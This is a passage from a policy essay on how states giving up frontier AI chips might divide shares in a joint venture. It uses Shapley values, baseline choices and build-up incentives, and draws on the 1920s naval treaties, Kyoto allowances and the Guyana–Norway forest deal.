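Suppose A, B and C could each wreck the agreement by staying out, perhaps because any one of them could carry on the race alone. The agreement is then worth nothing until the last of them joins. In a different case, the agreement needs C's chips and either A or B to use them. The table shows whose arrival completes the agreement.

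| Order of joining | Any state can wreck it | C is needed, plus A or B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | C |
| A, C, B | B | C |
| B, A, C | C | C |
| B, C, A | A | C |
| C, A, B | B | A |
| C, B, A | A | B |

If A, B and C can each wreck the agreement, each completes it in two of the six possible orders of joining and gets a third of the value. A gets no more for its 20 million H100-equivalents than C gets for its one million. If the agreement needs C and either A or B, C gets two-thirds, and A and B get a sixth each, although A has five times as many chips as B. State D adds nothing in either case, so it gets nothing. If D could also wreck the agreement, for example because it hosted the other states' laboratories, each of the four states would get a quarter in the first case.

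A proportional rule gives the same shares as the Shapley value only if every unit surrendered is worth the same, no matter who else has joined. Retiring chips may partly meet this condition, since fewer chips mean less computing power whoever owned them. But a treaty that leaves out one serious competitor may achieve very little, and then the amount each state gives up matters much less than a proportional rule implies.

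The two views can be combined because Shapley values are additive. Suppose half the agreement's value is proportional to the number of chips retired, and the other half appears only if A, B and C all join. A then gets 56.7%, B 24.7% and C 18.7%. Putting half the venture into a renunciation pool, divided in proportion to the chips each member retires, and splitting the rest equally would give the same result. This is a reason in principle to use the key for only part of the venture.

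The Shapley value also has problems. In the case where C needs only one partner, A and C together receive five-sixths of the value, but they could exclude B and keep all of it. B could make C the same offer, and the competition could reduce A's and B's shares to almost nothing. If A and B agreed to negotiate as one party, they would be as necessary as C and could expect their combined share to rise from a third to a half. Excluding B is also less attractive if B would then build frontier AI by itself, since this is again the case where any state can wreck the agreement.

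Most real cases will lie between these extremes. Suppose no state can achieve anything alone, but A and C together could secure 80% of the agreement's value, B and C 40%, and A and B 30%. The Shapley value then gives A about 38%, B 18% and C 43%. This calculation requires the members to agree on what every possible group could achieve, which takes seven figures for three states and 1,023 for ten. None of these figures can be observed, and each state would have a reason to exaggerate what groups could achieve with it, but not what they could achieve without it. The calculation is therefore more useful for checking a simpler rule than as the rule in a treaty.

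### Cruisers at Geneva

Governments have tried before to put different kinds of military strength on one scale. A treaty signed in Washington in 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. In the summer of 1927 the three countries met in Geneva to limit smaller warships. The talks broke down over cruisers, the fast, medium-sized ships that scouted for fleets and protected trade.

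The Americans wanted heavy cruisers of about 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, while the British wanted many light cruisers with six-inch guns. Richard Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1995) describes how the United States proposed applying the 5-5-3 ratio to each country's total cruiser tonnage, but Britain wanted to apply it only to heavy cruisers. A limit on total tonnage would have constrained the British, who needed a lot of ships, and a limit on heavy cruisers alone would have restricted the type the Americans preferred.

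Britain also used a calculation to argue that it needed 70 cruisers. Admiral Jellicoe assigned 25 to Britain's 15 battleships, five for every three. Of the other 45, about 12 would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving roughly one for every 2,500 miles of Britain's 80,000 miles of sea routes. But he admitted that the navy could not conceivably keep raiders out of most ports, so Fanning reads his argument as showing that 70 cruisers, or any other number, would be too few. The Americans refused to discuss a total above 400,000 tons, and neither side moved far enough to reach an agreement.

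Much of the quarrel was over large American cruisers, none of which had been launched yet. The British minister Winston Churchill doubted that the United States would build many of them without a treaty. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, the governments concluded from the Geneva talks that technical specialists could not reach agreement and should only advise.

### The yardstick

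In 1929 the new American president, Herbert Hoover, tried to get around the problem with a "yardstick" that would convert every ship into a common measure of fighting strength. The Secretary of State had already asked the navy for a yardstick in 1921, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Hoover's Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, proposed in a State Department telegram of 11 July 1929 to measure each ship by its displacement (its weight in tons), guns and age. He left out armour and speed, allowed for different weightings in different classes of ship, and did not expect the result to be "a mathematical nicety".

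Another State Department telegram later that month made a new 10,000-ton cruiser with eight-inch guns the standard unit, much as analysts now use the H100. Cruisers that were older or had smaller guns would count for less. For example, a 7,000-ton cruiser discounted 20% for its age and then 30% for its guns would count as 3,920 tons. Stimson thought the only technical question left was how large the two discounts should be.

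The discounts caused most of the difficulty. Britain's prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, first thought that one large cruiser was worth between two and a half and four and a half small ones, and later that it was worth "almost an infinity" of them. The year before, an American admiral had written that a 10,000-ton cruiser with six-inch guns would have no chance against one with eight-inch guns. He may have been right about a duel. But a navy guarding trade routes has to be in many places at once, and two small ships can be better for that than one large one, so no single discount could be correct for both purposes.

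Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, believed experts could define a ship's fighting value but doubted that an international commission of them would agree, according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. The American navy's senior advisory board objected that one class of ship could not be compared with another. It also worried that a yardstick for comparing ships might leave the United States in an inferior position, which suggests it was judging the formula by its results. On 3 February 1930, at the start of the London conference, the British and American delegates agreed that a yardstick was impossible.

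### What the London treaty settled

They then bargained over numbers. The Americans had wanted 21 heavy cruisers and the British had offered them 15, so they settled on 18, and the Americans accepted a lower total tonnage in return. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930) set these limits for the end of 1936, in tons.

| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
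|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty kept all three elements of the yardstick, but as simple rules, so nobody had to estimate how much a ship's strength changed with each year of age or inch of gun calibre. Every navy used the same definition of displacement to weigh its ships. A gun calibre of 6.1 inches separated heavy cruisers from light ones. A navy could replace a ship once it reached a set age, which was 20 years for most newer cruisers and 13 for submarines.

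The treaty did contain one exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers. In place of each of its last three heavy cruisers, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light ones. This figure almost certainly came from a subtraction rather than a technical estimate. If the United States made all three exchanges, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones, for a total of 338,998 tons, two tons short of Britain's 339,000. The negotiators seem to have started from equal totals and worked backwards to the rate.

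Keeping the classes separate also helped with Japan. It wanted 70% of the American level, while the Americans favoured 60%. Japan's limit was 60% of the American one for heavy cruisers, 70% for light cruisers and destroyers, and 100% for submarines. Its combined limit for all four classes was almost exactly 70% of the American one, so each government could point to a figure close to the one it had asked for.

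A venture cannot copy this method completely. The naval powers were setting ceilings, so they could limit submarines without deciding how many submarines equal a cruiser. A venture's members must give each state a single share in the end. They can keep chips and factories in separate pools, but they still have to decide how much money goes into each.

### A modern index of AI strength

Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group compare AI in the United States, its main partners and China in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026). The partner group, "Other G7+", includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union. The researchers divide the technology into eight layers and convert market shares in each into a score from 0 to 4. Within a layer, they average the scores of its parts.

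| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Goujon and colleagues designed the scores to show where each side is strong, not to divide a venture. If the members added up the scores for each layer and divided a pool in proportion to the totals, the result would depend heavily on which layers they included.

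| Layers included | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 33.8% | 21.5% | 44.7% |
| Semiconductors, cloud and models | 47.7% | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| Semiconductors and cloud | 48.7% | 32.1% | 19.2% |
| Cloud alone | 77.5% | 0% | 22.5% |

China receives the largest share if all eight layers count, but less than a quarter if only cloud infrastructure counts. Chinese negotiators could cite the report's argument that a narrow focus on chips, cloud and models overstates the United States' strength. The Americans could reply that refining rare earths and assembling smartphones have little to do with training frontier models, and that China would not be giving up either activity. The American argument suits a renunciation key better, because such a key rewards states for what they give up rather than for their general strength in technology.

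Simple averages also contain weights that nobody chose. The three scores for AI models add up to 5.4 and those for energy to 2.9, so adding the layers gives models almost twice the weight of energy. The United States scores just 0.7 for semiconductors, barely ahead of China, although American companies design most of the world's best AI chips. Goujon and colleagues calculate that score from manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication, but not chip design. A geometric mean of all eight layers would give the other G7+ countries nothing because they score zero for cloud infrastructure, even though nobody can make advanced AI chips without them.

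### Choices for the negotiators

A single measure, such as working chips, is easier to audit and explain, but states will keep whatever it leaves out. Under a key based on chips alone, C would get 4% of the pool and would almost certainly keep its factories. More measures cover more of what matters and give each state something to win, as in London, but each one adds a weight to argue about and something else to inspect. Two separate pools, one for chips and one for production, seem a reasonable compromise. Members can add another measure when they can name something dangerous that a state could keep without it.

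The members must also decide whether to fix the weights. Scarcity in AI shifts quickly, so weights that look sensible at signing could be wrong five years later. But revising them is dangerous for a state that has already given up its capability. If C dismantled its factories under equal weights and the others then voted for 80 to 20, its share of the pool would fall from 44.5% to 20.2%, and it would have little left to bargain with. The London treaty fixed its limits until the end of 1936 and required a conference in 1935 to negotiate a replacement. A venture could similarly fix its weights for a set period and then renegotiate them for future surrenders, leaving the shares already earned unchanged.

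The larger the renunciation pool, the more the choice of weights matters. Changing from equal weights to 80 to 20 reduces C's share of the whole venture by about 10 percentage points if the pool is 40% of the venture, and by about 5 points if it is 20%. A small pool makes the weights easier to settle, but it may not offer enough to the states with the most to give up. Members could get a similar effect by applying a schedule that flattens the largest claims.

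It makes sense to negotiate the weights and the size of the pool together. Suppose the four states divide everything outside the pool equally, and A will join only if it gets at least 40% of the venture. Two packages would satisfy A.

| Package | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of 75%, equal weights | 40% | 14% | 40% | 6% |
| Pool of 37%, weights of 80 to 20 | 40% | 21% | 23% | 16% |

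A has no reason to prefer either pool. C would push hard for the large pool, while B and D would want the small one. If C could block the agreement by keeping its factories open, B and D might have to accept the large pool or compensate C in some other way.

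## Choosing the baseline

After the members have agreed on the weights, they must still choose the baseline from which to measure how much capability each state gives up. If a state keeps none, its claim on the pool equals its baseline.

Suppose only states A and B take part, and both give up all their chips. At signing, A has 20 million H100-equivalents and doubles its stock every 18 months, while B has 4 million and doubles its stock every nine months. The table shows six baselines that negotiators might propose, in millions of H100-equivalents.

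| Baseline | A | B | Split of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months before signing | 10 | 1 | 91% / 9% |
| Average over those 18 months | 14.4 | 2.2 | 87% / 13% |
| Day of signing | 20 | 4 | 83% / 17% |
| Signing plus chips due within nine months | 28.3 | 8 | 78% / 22% |
| Projection 18 months ahead | 40 | 16 | 71% / 29% |
| Projection three years ahead | 80 | 64 | 56% / 44% |

If the pool is worth $500 billion, B's share is $45 billion under the earliest baseline and $222 billion under the latest. If the members use the day of signing as the baseline, each month of delay moves about $2.7 billion from A to B, so B has a reason to stall. If both states grew at the same pace, the date would not affect the split, because the key depends only on the ratio between them.

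### What each baseline credits

A state can no longer inflate what it held at a past date, but a baseline set then leaves out everything the state has added since. B had only 1 million H100-equivalents 18 months before signing, so the first 3 million it gives up would earn it nothing.

An average also favours slow-growing states, though less strongly, and it limits the effect of a single large delivery. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had a capacity of 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A state with 1 million H100-equivalents could raise its total by 30% by opening a site of that size a week before the count, but its 18-month average would barely change.

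A baseline set on the day of signing comes closest to what inspectors can check, because B gets credit for the 4 million H100-equivalents it gives up. The members would still need to say which day they mean. The governments that signed the Washington naval treaty on 6 February 1922 did not deposit their ratifications until 17 August 1923, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States. Over a gap that long, the split between A and B would move from 83/17 to 71/29.

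A projection credits states for chips that don't exist yet. Under the 18-month projection, B's baseline is 16 million H100-equivalents, so it could keep all 4 million it has now and still have an R of 12 million. If A gave up everything, B would receive 23% of the pool without shutting down a single chip, which is more than the 17% it would get for giving up everything under a signing-day baseline. Members who use a projection therefore need a separate rule that forces each state to hand over the chips it has.

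### How fast the numbers move

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Other estimates give different rates, partly because they measure different things. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth in the world's total computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future, measures capacity by electricity use. It projects that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because chipmakers cannot get enough advanced lithography machines.

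Over two years, these growth rates would turn B's 4 million H100-equivalents into 44 million at 3.3-fold a year, 25 million at 2.5-fold or 19 million at 2.2-fold. If the members applied one rate to both states, the split would stay at 83/17, so they would mainly argue over whether B would grow faster than A. If A grew 2.2-fold a year and B 3.3-fold, B's share would rise to 31% after two years. Each state would therefore have reason to argue that the other was about to run short of electricity, money or chips.

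It is also unclear which real state a later date would favour. In the example the runner-up grows faster, but customs data show the American share of new computing power rising. If that trend continues, the United States should want a late date. Yet Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of the world's computing capacity, measured by electricity, will rise from about 11% to about 15% by 2031. China might therefore accept a date in the past or a long projection more readily than the day of signing.

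### Unfinished ships at Washington

The naval powers faced a similar problem at the Washington conference of 1921–22. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) when Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed that they stop for ten years and keep their fleets in a 5-5-3 ratio.

Hughes explained his method in a November 1921 telegram, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He measured each navy by its existing strength plus the work already done on unfinished ships. A half-finished ship counted as half a ship of its size, according to a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Hughes thought this put Japan closer to 50% of American strength than 60%, so he considered his offer of 60% generous. He refused to set ratios by national needs because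 he expected that to restart the competition.

Japan's delegates used a different count, which put existing strength at 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. They probably left out most of the unfinished ships, since the United States had 15 of them and still came out far behind Britain. Britain accepted parity with the United States anyway because it feared finishing third if the naval race continued.

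Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, also set out how much each navy would scrap or cancel. The United States would give up 227,740 tons of older ships and new ships that would have totaled 618,000 tons. Britain would give up 411,375 tons of older ships and 172,000 tons of new ones, and Japan would give up 159,828 tons of older ships and 289,100 tons of new ones. These figures show how the three powers would have fared under a renunciation key, although the powers did not divide anything in proportion to what they gave up.

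| How unfinished ships count | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| At half their planned tonnage | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| At their full planned tonnage | 45% | 31% | 24% |

Britain would have had the largest share if only finished ships counted, and the United States would have if unfinished ones counted even fairly generously. The Americans had a serious claim to credit for unfinished ships, as they had already spent more than $330 million on 15 of them, some over 80% complete. But the American plan gave Japan no credit for eight ships that existed only on paper. It did count two others that Japan had not begun to build, because the shipyards had assembled some of the material.

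The most bitter dispute was over the *Mutsu*, Japan's newest battleship. Hughes listed it as launched but unfinished, which meant it would be scrapped. The Japanese navy had commissioned it on 24 October 1921, 19 days before he spoke, and schoolchildren had helped to pay for it. Under a renunciation key that counted only finished ships, classing the *Mutsu*'s 33,800 tons as finished would have raised Japan's share from 20% to 23%.

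In December Hughes let Japan keep the *Mutsu*. Britain's conditions, according to a report in Papers Past, were that the ratio should not change and that Japan should scrap older tonnage to compensate. The United States could then finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones, if both scrapped older ships in exchange. EBSCO gives the limits first proposed as about 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. The treaty set them at 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000, so the combined limit rose by about 65,000 tons, almost twice the weight of the *Mutsu*.

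A venture could end up with the same kind of compromise. If B refused to give up one data centre, the members could let every state keep a little more in the same proportion. No state's share of the pool would change, but more frontier capability would remain in the world. It would be safer to offer B money from outside the renunciation pool and insist that the data centre close.

### Counting announced data centres

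Governments and companies have announced far more data centres than they have begun to build. Europe 2031 lists plans for almost 24 gigawatts of capacity, 5 of them in the United Arab Emirates and the rest in Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The whole world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Some of these projects will never open, and Europe 2031 says the multi-gigawatt ones may be riskier than those in the United States or Europe.

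If announcements counted in full, these six countries could claim a large part of the pool just by cancelling plans. Hughes's treatment of Japan's paper ships suggests giving no credit for a data centre until someone has spent substantial money on it.

His rule for half-finished ships is harder to copy because a half-built hull was little use to anyone else, whereas chips can move from one building to another. It therefore makes sense to count the chips a state has received, whether or not their building is ready, and to count nothing for the building itself. If D had spent $3 billion on a site that was still empty, the members could refund that money without giving D a share. They also should not credit chips on order if the pool already pays C for closing its factories.

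The members should also avoid counting planned sites in gigawatts, though developers usually announce them that way. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computing power. By Europe 2031's figures, China has 11.5% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents.

### Kyoto and capability already lost

Some of the older British ships in Hughes's plan had gone to the scrapyard before he proposed it. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, credited countries on a much larger scale for reductions that had already happened. It set limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012 and let them sell any allowances they did not need. For most countries, the limit was a percentage of their 1990 emissions.

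Russia and Ukraine only had to hold their emissions at the 1990 level. Their carbon dioxide emissions had peaked in the late 1980s and then dropped sharply as the Soviet economy collapsed (Victor, 2001). The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2013) criticises the negotiators for using 1990 despite this drop. Both countries received allowances, which critics called "hot air", for pollution that had stopped years earlier.

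Point Carbon (2012), a market research firm, estimated Russia's surplus for the period at 5.9 billion tonnes and Ukraine's at 2.6 billion, together almost two-thirds of all surplus allowances. I4CE (2014), a French climate research institute, found that the 36 countries in the scheme had promised to cut emissions by 4% and actually cut them by 24%. But most of this apparent success came from reductions that the former communist countries had made before 1997, which equalled 18.5% of all base-year emissions.

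The surplus was difficult to remove once countries owned it. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warned that Russia might leave the climate treaty if the others cancelled its allowances against its will. In 2012 governments changed the rules to prevent new surpluses, and several promised not to buy old ones. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty Targets* (2019) still counted 14.1 billion unused allowances from the first period.

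An AI baseline set in the past could have the same effect. Suppose B had 8 million H100-equivalents in the baseline year, but a financial crisis then forced its companies to sell half of them abroad, leaving 4 million at signing. If B gave those up, it would get credit for 8 million and 29% of the pool, instead of 4 million and 17%. It could also keep all 4 million and still get 17% without giving anything up, much as Russia could sell allowances without cutting its emissions.

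The members can prevent this by using either the past baseline or what the state holds at signing, whichever is lower. B's baseline would then be 4 million. But a state that shut down chips early for safety would lose credit for them. To avoid discouraging early restraint, the members could let states retire chips under inspection before the treaty is ready and count those chips later.

A state might also have lost its capability in a war. A similar problem arose at the Washington conference, where Hughes postponed discussing the tonnage of France and Italy because the First World War had affected their fleets. The treaty limited each to 175,000 tons, a third of the American figure. But neither had to destroy any ships, as Salmond (1922) notes in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate. Both could also begin building replacements in 1927, whereas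 Japan had to wait until 1931. France and Italy got these more favourable terms even though nobody had estimated what their fleets would have been without the war.

Kyoto's surplus may also have helped keep Russia in the treaty, which had some value to the others. But if a venture needs to pay a state to join, it can do so from outside the renunciation pool, in an amount the other members can see. The state then cannot use an inflated baseline to keep chips it was supposed to surrender.

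### Guyana and forests that were not under threat

Norway agreed in 2009 to pay Guyana, a small, heavily forested country, for keeping its deforestation low. To calculate the payments, the two governments compared the area cleared each year with a "reference level", which they first set at 0.45% of the forest a year. According to Forest Trends' *Writing the Rules for a New REDD Paradigm*, they based this level on the studies of Guyana then available and on average deforestation in other countries.

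A better analysis of satellite images then showed that Guyana had been losing only about 0.02% a year, so it could have cleared its forest 20 times as fast and still stayed within the reference level. Environmental groups objected, and in 2011 the governments changed the terms. Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011) reports that they lowered the level to 0.27%. Payments would also shrink if deforestation rose above 0.056%, the rate in the first period of the agreement, and stop at 0.1%.

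Whether Guyana had reduced deforestation depended on the baseline. Its deforestation rate of 0.056% was 0.394 percentage points below the original reference level and 0.214 points below the revised one, but more than double its average over the previous 20 years.

There was still a reasonable case for setting the baseline above the historical rate. If Norway had used Guyana's historical rate, Guyana would have earned nothing for having protected its forest, and only countries that had cleared a lot could have been paid for stopping. Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* reports on research, disputed by Guyana, suggesting that the payments had been holding back deforestation. If the research is right, deforestation without the payments would have exceeded the historical rate.

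State D, which has never built frontier AI, is in Guyana's position. The members could credit it with the average for countries of its size and wealth, but this would shrink the other members' shares considerably if many countries qualified. Suppose the average is 500,000 H100-equivalents and 20 states with no chips sign. Together they would get credit for 10 million and take 29% of the pool. A's share would fall from 83% to 59%, even though most of the 20 would probably never have built frontier AI.

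The revised agreement with Norway offers a better model because the two governments treated the reference level as temporary. A memorandum published by the Norwegian government said that a future system under the UN climate convention would define how to set such levels. The Government of Guyana's *Explanatory Note* says that payments were based first on deliberately cautious estimates, because Guyana had little capacity to monitor its forest, and then on better measurements. Norway's support eventually came to about $220 million, according to Caribbean Today's *Guyana Becomes First Country to be Issued Carbon Credits*.

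Norway could correct its mistake after two years because it paid as results came in. A permanent share in the venture would be much harder to reduce. The members could instead pay states like D yearly for as long as they build nothing, and stop paying any state that crosses a set limit. They could reserve actual shares for states that can show what they gave up, such as a signed contract for chips or a data centre with funding and a power supply.

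### What a state has, or what it was denied

Export controls raise the opposite problem, because they hold a state below the level it would otherwise have reached. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia made for China accounted for around 15% of its sales while exporting them was legal. If China could buy 15% of the roughly 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026, it would receive about 3.5 million. That is nearly twice its estimated stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

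This figure is only a rough guide. The 15% is a share of revenue, and the versions made for China were weaker than Nvidia's best. Without the controls, China might have bought more from Nvidia and made fewer chips of its own. Smugglers have also supplied some of the chips that the controls were meant to block, so crediting a state for both smuggled chips and the ones it was denied would count some chips twice.

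The controls can raise A's compute as well as lower B's. Europe 2031 argues that the supply chain is close to its limit, so chips that one country cannot buy mostly go to another. Suppose A's controls kept 4 million H100-equivalents from B, and A's companies bought them instead. Without the controls, A would have 16 million and B 8 million, and B's share would be 33% instead of 17%.

A would reply that B cannot give up chips it never had, and that crediting B for them would make nobody safer. The participation argument partly supports A, because B would still face the controls if the talks failed, and its reservation value should reflect that. But B would also be giving up the chance that the controls end. If B puts that chance at 30% and expects that it would then have 8 million H100-equivalents, its expected stock is 5.2 million, and it could claim about 21% of the pool.

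B objects that it is unfair for A to own more of the venture because of A's own restrictions. Gauthier's condition, that a bargain should exclude advantages gained by making others worse off, supports this objection only in part. B is no worse off when A refuses to sell its own chips than if A did not exist, but B is worse off when A stops C from selling chips to B. B's claim is therefore stronger for chips it could have bought from third countries.

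The members could start with what each state has on a common date and add only documented orders, meaning chips that B's companies had paid for and that A blocked with a rule introduced after the talks began. Estimating everything B might have bought would bring back all the problems of a projection. If such a rule diverted 500,000 H100-equivalents from B's companies to A's, the members would count 19.5 million for A and 4.5 million for B. B's share would rise only from 17% to 19%, but A would gain nothing by tightening its controls just before signing.

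That would leave B with no credit for the years of controls before the talks. Japan had a similar grievance in 1921, as its navy believed it needed 70% of American strength. According to 1914-1918-online, Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato, accepted 60% in return for a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. China might likewise accept a baseline that counts only what it has if the United States agreed to lift its controls on chips for ordinary AI services.

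## Stopping states from building up in order to surrender

Any baseline that counts recent purchases gives states a reason to buy more. Build-up for surrender means acquiring capability mainly to receive a larger share of the venture for giving it up. If several states do this at once, they can spend enormous sums without changing anyone's share.

### What a race for shares costs

Economists study such races with contest models, in which rivals spend money to win a prize or a larger part of one. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out the standard version. Suppose n equal states start with no chips. State i spends Gᵢ on chips, surrenders all of them, and receives a part of the pool in proportion to its spending. If the pool is worth V, its net gain is:

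V × Gᵢ / (G₁ + … + Gₙ) − Gᵢ

Each state chooses the spending that is best for it, given what the others spend. If S is total spending, one more dollar raises state i's receipts by V(S − Gᵢ)/S², so the state keeps buying until that figure falls to one dollar. When all the states spend the same amount, S equals nG, and the result is:

G = V(n − 1) / n²

With two states and a pool of $400 billion, each spends $100 billion on chips. Each then receives half the pool, as it would have if each had bought a single chip. But if one state spent only $50 billion while its rival still spent $100 billion, it would get a third of the pool, and its net gain would fall from $100 billion to about $83 billion.

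States waste more of the pool when more of them compete. Four states would spend $75 billion each, or $300 billion in total, and ten would spend $360 billion in total.

These figures assume that surrendered chips are worth nothing to the state that bought them. In practice, a state might use the chips for a year first, or keep them under a freeze and hope to get them back. If the chips keep half their value for their owner, each dollar of purchases costs a net 50 cents, and the two states each buy $200 billion worth, twice as much as before. Each still loses $100 billion, so letting states keep some of the chips' value makes the build-up larger without saving them money.

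### Who has the most to gain

Real states start with very different stocks of chips. In the example used for the weights, A has 20 million H100-equivalents, B has 4 million, C has 1 million and D has none. Suppose the members divide a $500 billion pool by chips alone and an H100-equivalent costs $25,000. The table shows how much one more chip would add to the value of each state's share.

| | A | B | C | D |
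|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from one more chip | $4,000 | $16,800 | $19,200 | $20,000 |
| Gain as a percentage of the price | 16% | 67% | 77% | 80% |

The key works like a subsidy for buying chips. At these prices, no state would buy chips just to shred them. But if the chips keep half their value, the net cost of each chip is $12,500, and every state except A profits from buying more.

If D were the only state to buy chips in order to surrender them, it would keep buying until another chip added no more than $12,500 to the value of its share. It would then have about 6.6 million chips, well above B's stock, and no other use for them. The chips would cost D $83 billion, net of the value they keep, and earn it 21% of the pool, worth $105 billion. A's share would shrink by $84 billion.

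State C might build up even if it had to destroy everything, because it makes chips and does not have to pay the market price. If its factories can produce a chip for $8,000, it would gain $11,200 by destroying that chip for a credit of $19,200.

One objection is that states and companies are already buying chips as fast as they can, with no prospect of shares in a venture. A 16% subsidy is small compared with their commercial motives, and companies would receive it only if their government passed it on. This objection seems right for a leader like A. Most of what A buys before signing would be ordinary investment, and the other members would be wrong to treat it as a trick.

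The argument is weaker for B and fails for D, which has no AI companies and few customers. The allocation key adds the most incentive to build in states that otherwise have the least reason to do so. But these states may also find it hardest to build, since they need electricity, export licences and willing suppliers.

Limited supply would restrain the build-up too. Chip factories take years to expand, so in the short run D could get 6.6 million chips only by outbidding other buyers. The world's total would hardly change, and chipmakers would capture part of the pool's value through higher prices. That is wasteful and unfair to the other members, but less dangerous than a larger world stock. If the talks dragged on for several years, the higher prices would help pay for new factories.

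### Bargaining also rewards arming

Even without a renunciation key, states would have a reason to build, because a stronger programme raises a state's reservation value. The key should therefore be compared with other ways of dividing the venture, some of which reward strength more than others.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties that claim the same land. Each party divides its people between making goods and making guns. The guns determine who would probably win a fight, but both parties prefer to share the land by agreement, so the guns only affect the terms of the agreement.

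The study compares three ways of sharing. "Split the surplus" gives both parties the same gain over what they would expect from fighting. "Equal sacrifice" makes both give up the same amount from the best deal each could hope for. A party's best deal is what would remain if its rival accepted the bare minimum. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lies between these two.

If the parties are alike, each gets half the land under all three rules. But they make the most guns under "split the surplus" and the fewest under "equal sacrifice", so both are better off under "equal sacrifice" because they waste less. A party's guns add directly to its claim under "split the surplus" but help only indirectly under "equal sacrifice", where making them also uses up resources and so lowers the best outcome the party could have hoped for.

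The ranking can fail when the parties are very different. In numerical tests, Anbarci and colleagues found that it failed only when the differences were substantial, but those between A and D certainly are. The more general lesson is probably safer to apply to AI: the less a rule responds to strength, the less a party gains by acquiring it.

Nash's solution does not do especially well by this standard. It behaved much like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in simulations, and a later extension, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that Nash's solution always leads to some arming. At least one of the other rules can maintain peace without arming if the parties have enough to gain from trade.

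A proportional key could even discourage build-up compared with open bargaining. In a winner-takes-all race, a small advantage in chips can become a large advantage in bargaining, so an extra chip might add less to a state's share under the key than under open bargaining.

The prospect of a settlement can also encourage arming by making it less risky. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two players who each decide in secret whether to arm, then make demands on a disputed prize and fight if their demands are incompatible. If war destroys 20% of the prize, an armed player beats an unarmed one 80% of the time, and arming costs 9% of the prize, the model's formulas imply that each player arms half the time. War follows when both have armed, which happens a quarter of the time.

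If the players hold peace talks before making demands, war becomes less likely for any given level of arming. But war was the main punishment for arming, so the players arm more often and end up fighting more often too. This result holds when arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

A venture that buys out AI programmes could have a similar effect. A state unsure whether to enter the race has less to fear from losing if it expects the winners to pay it to stop.

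Meirowitz and colleagues find that a mediator can avoid the problem by having each player report its strength privately, then proposing terms that sometimes leave a strong player unaware that its opponent is weak. The strong player then accepts a more modest deal, so players gain less from being strong and fewer of them arm. A renunciation key cannot easily use this method, because members have to see what each state gives up before they can calculate its share. The model does not establish whether inspections that reveal each side's strength would lead to more arming or less.

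### Plants that made waste in order to destroy it

The clearest real example of building up in order to surrender comes from the chemical industry. Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), plants in developing countries could earn carbon credits by burning this HFC-23. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, and a buyer in a rich country could use each credit to cover a tonne of carbon dioxide.

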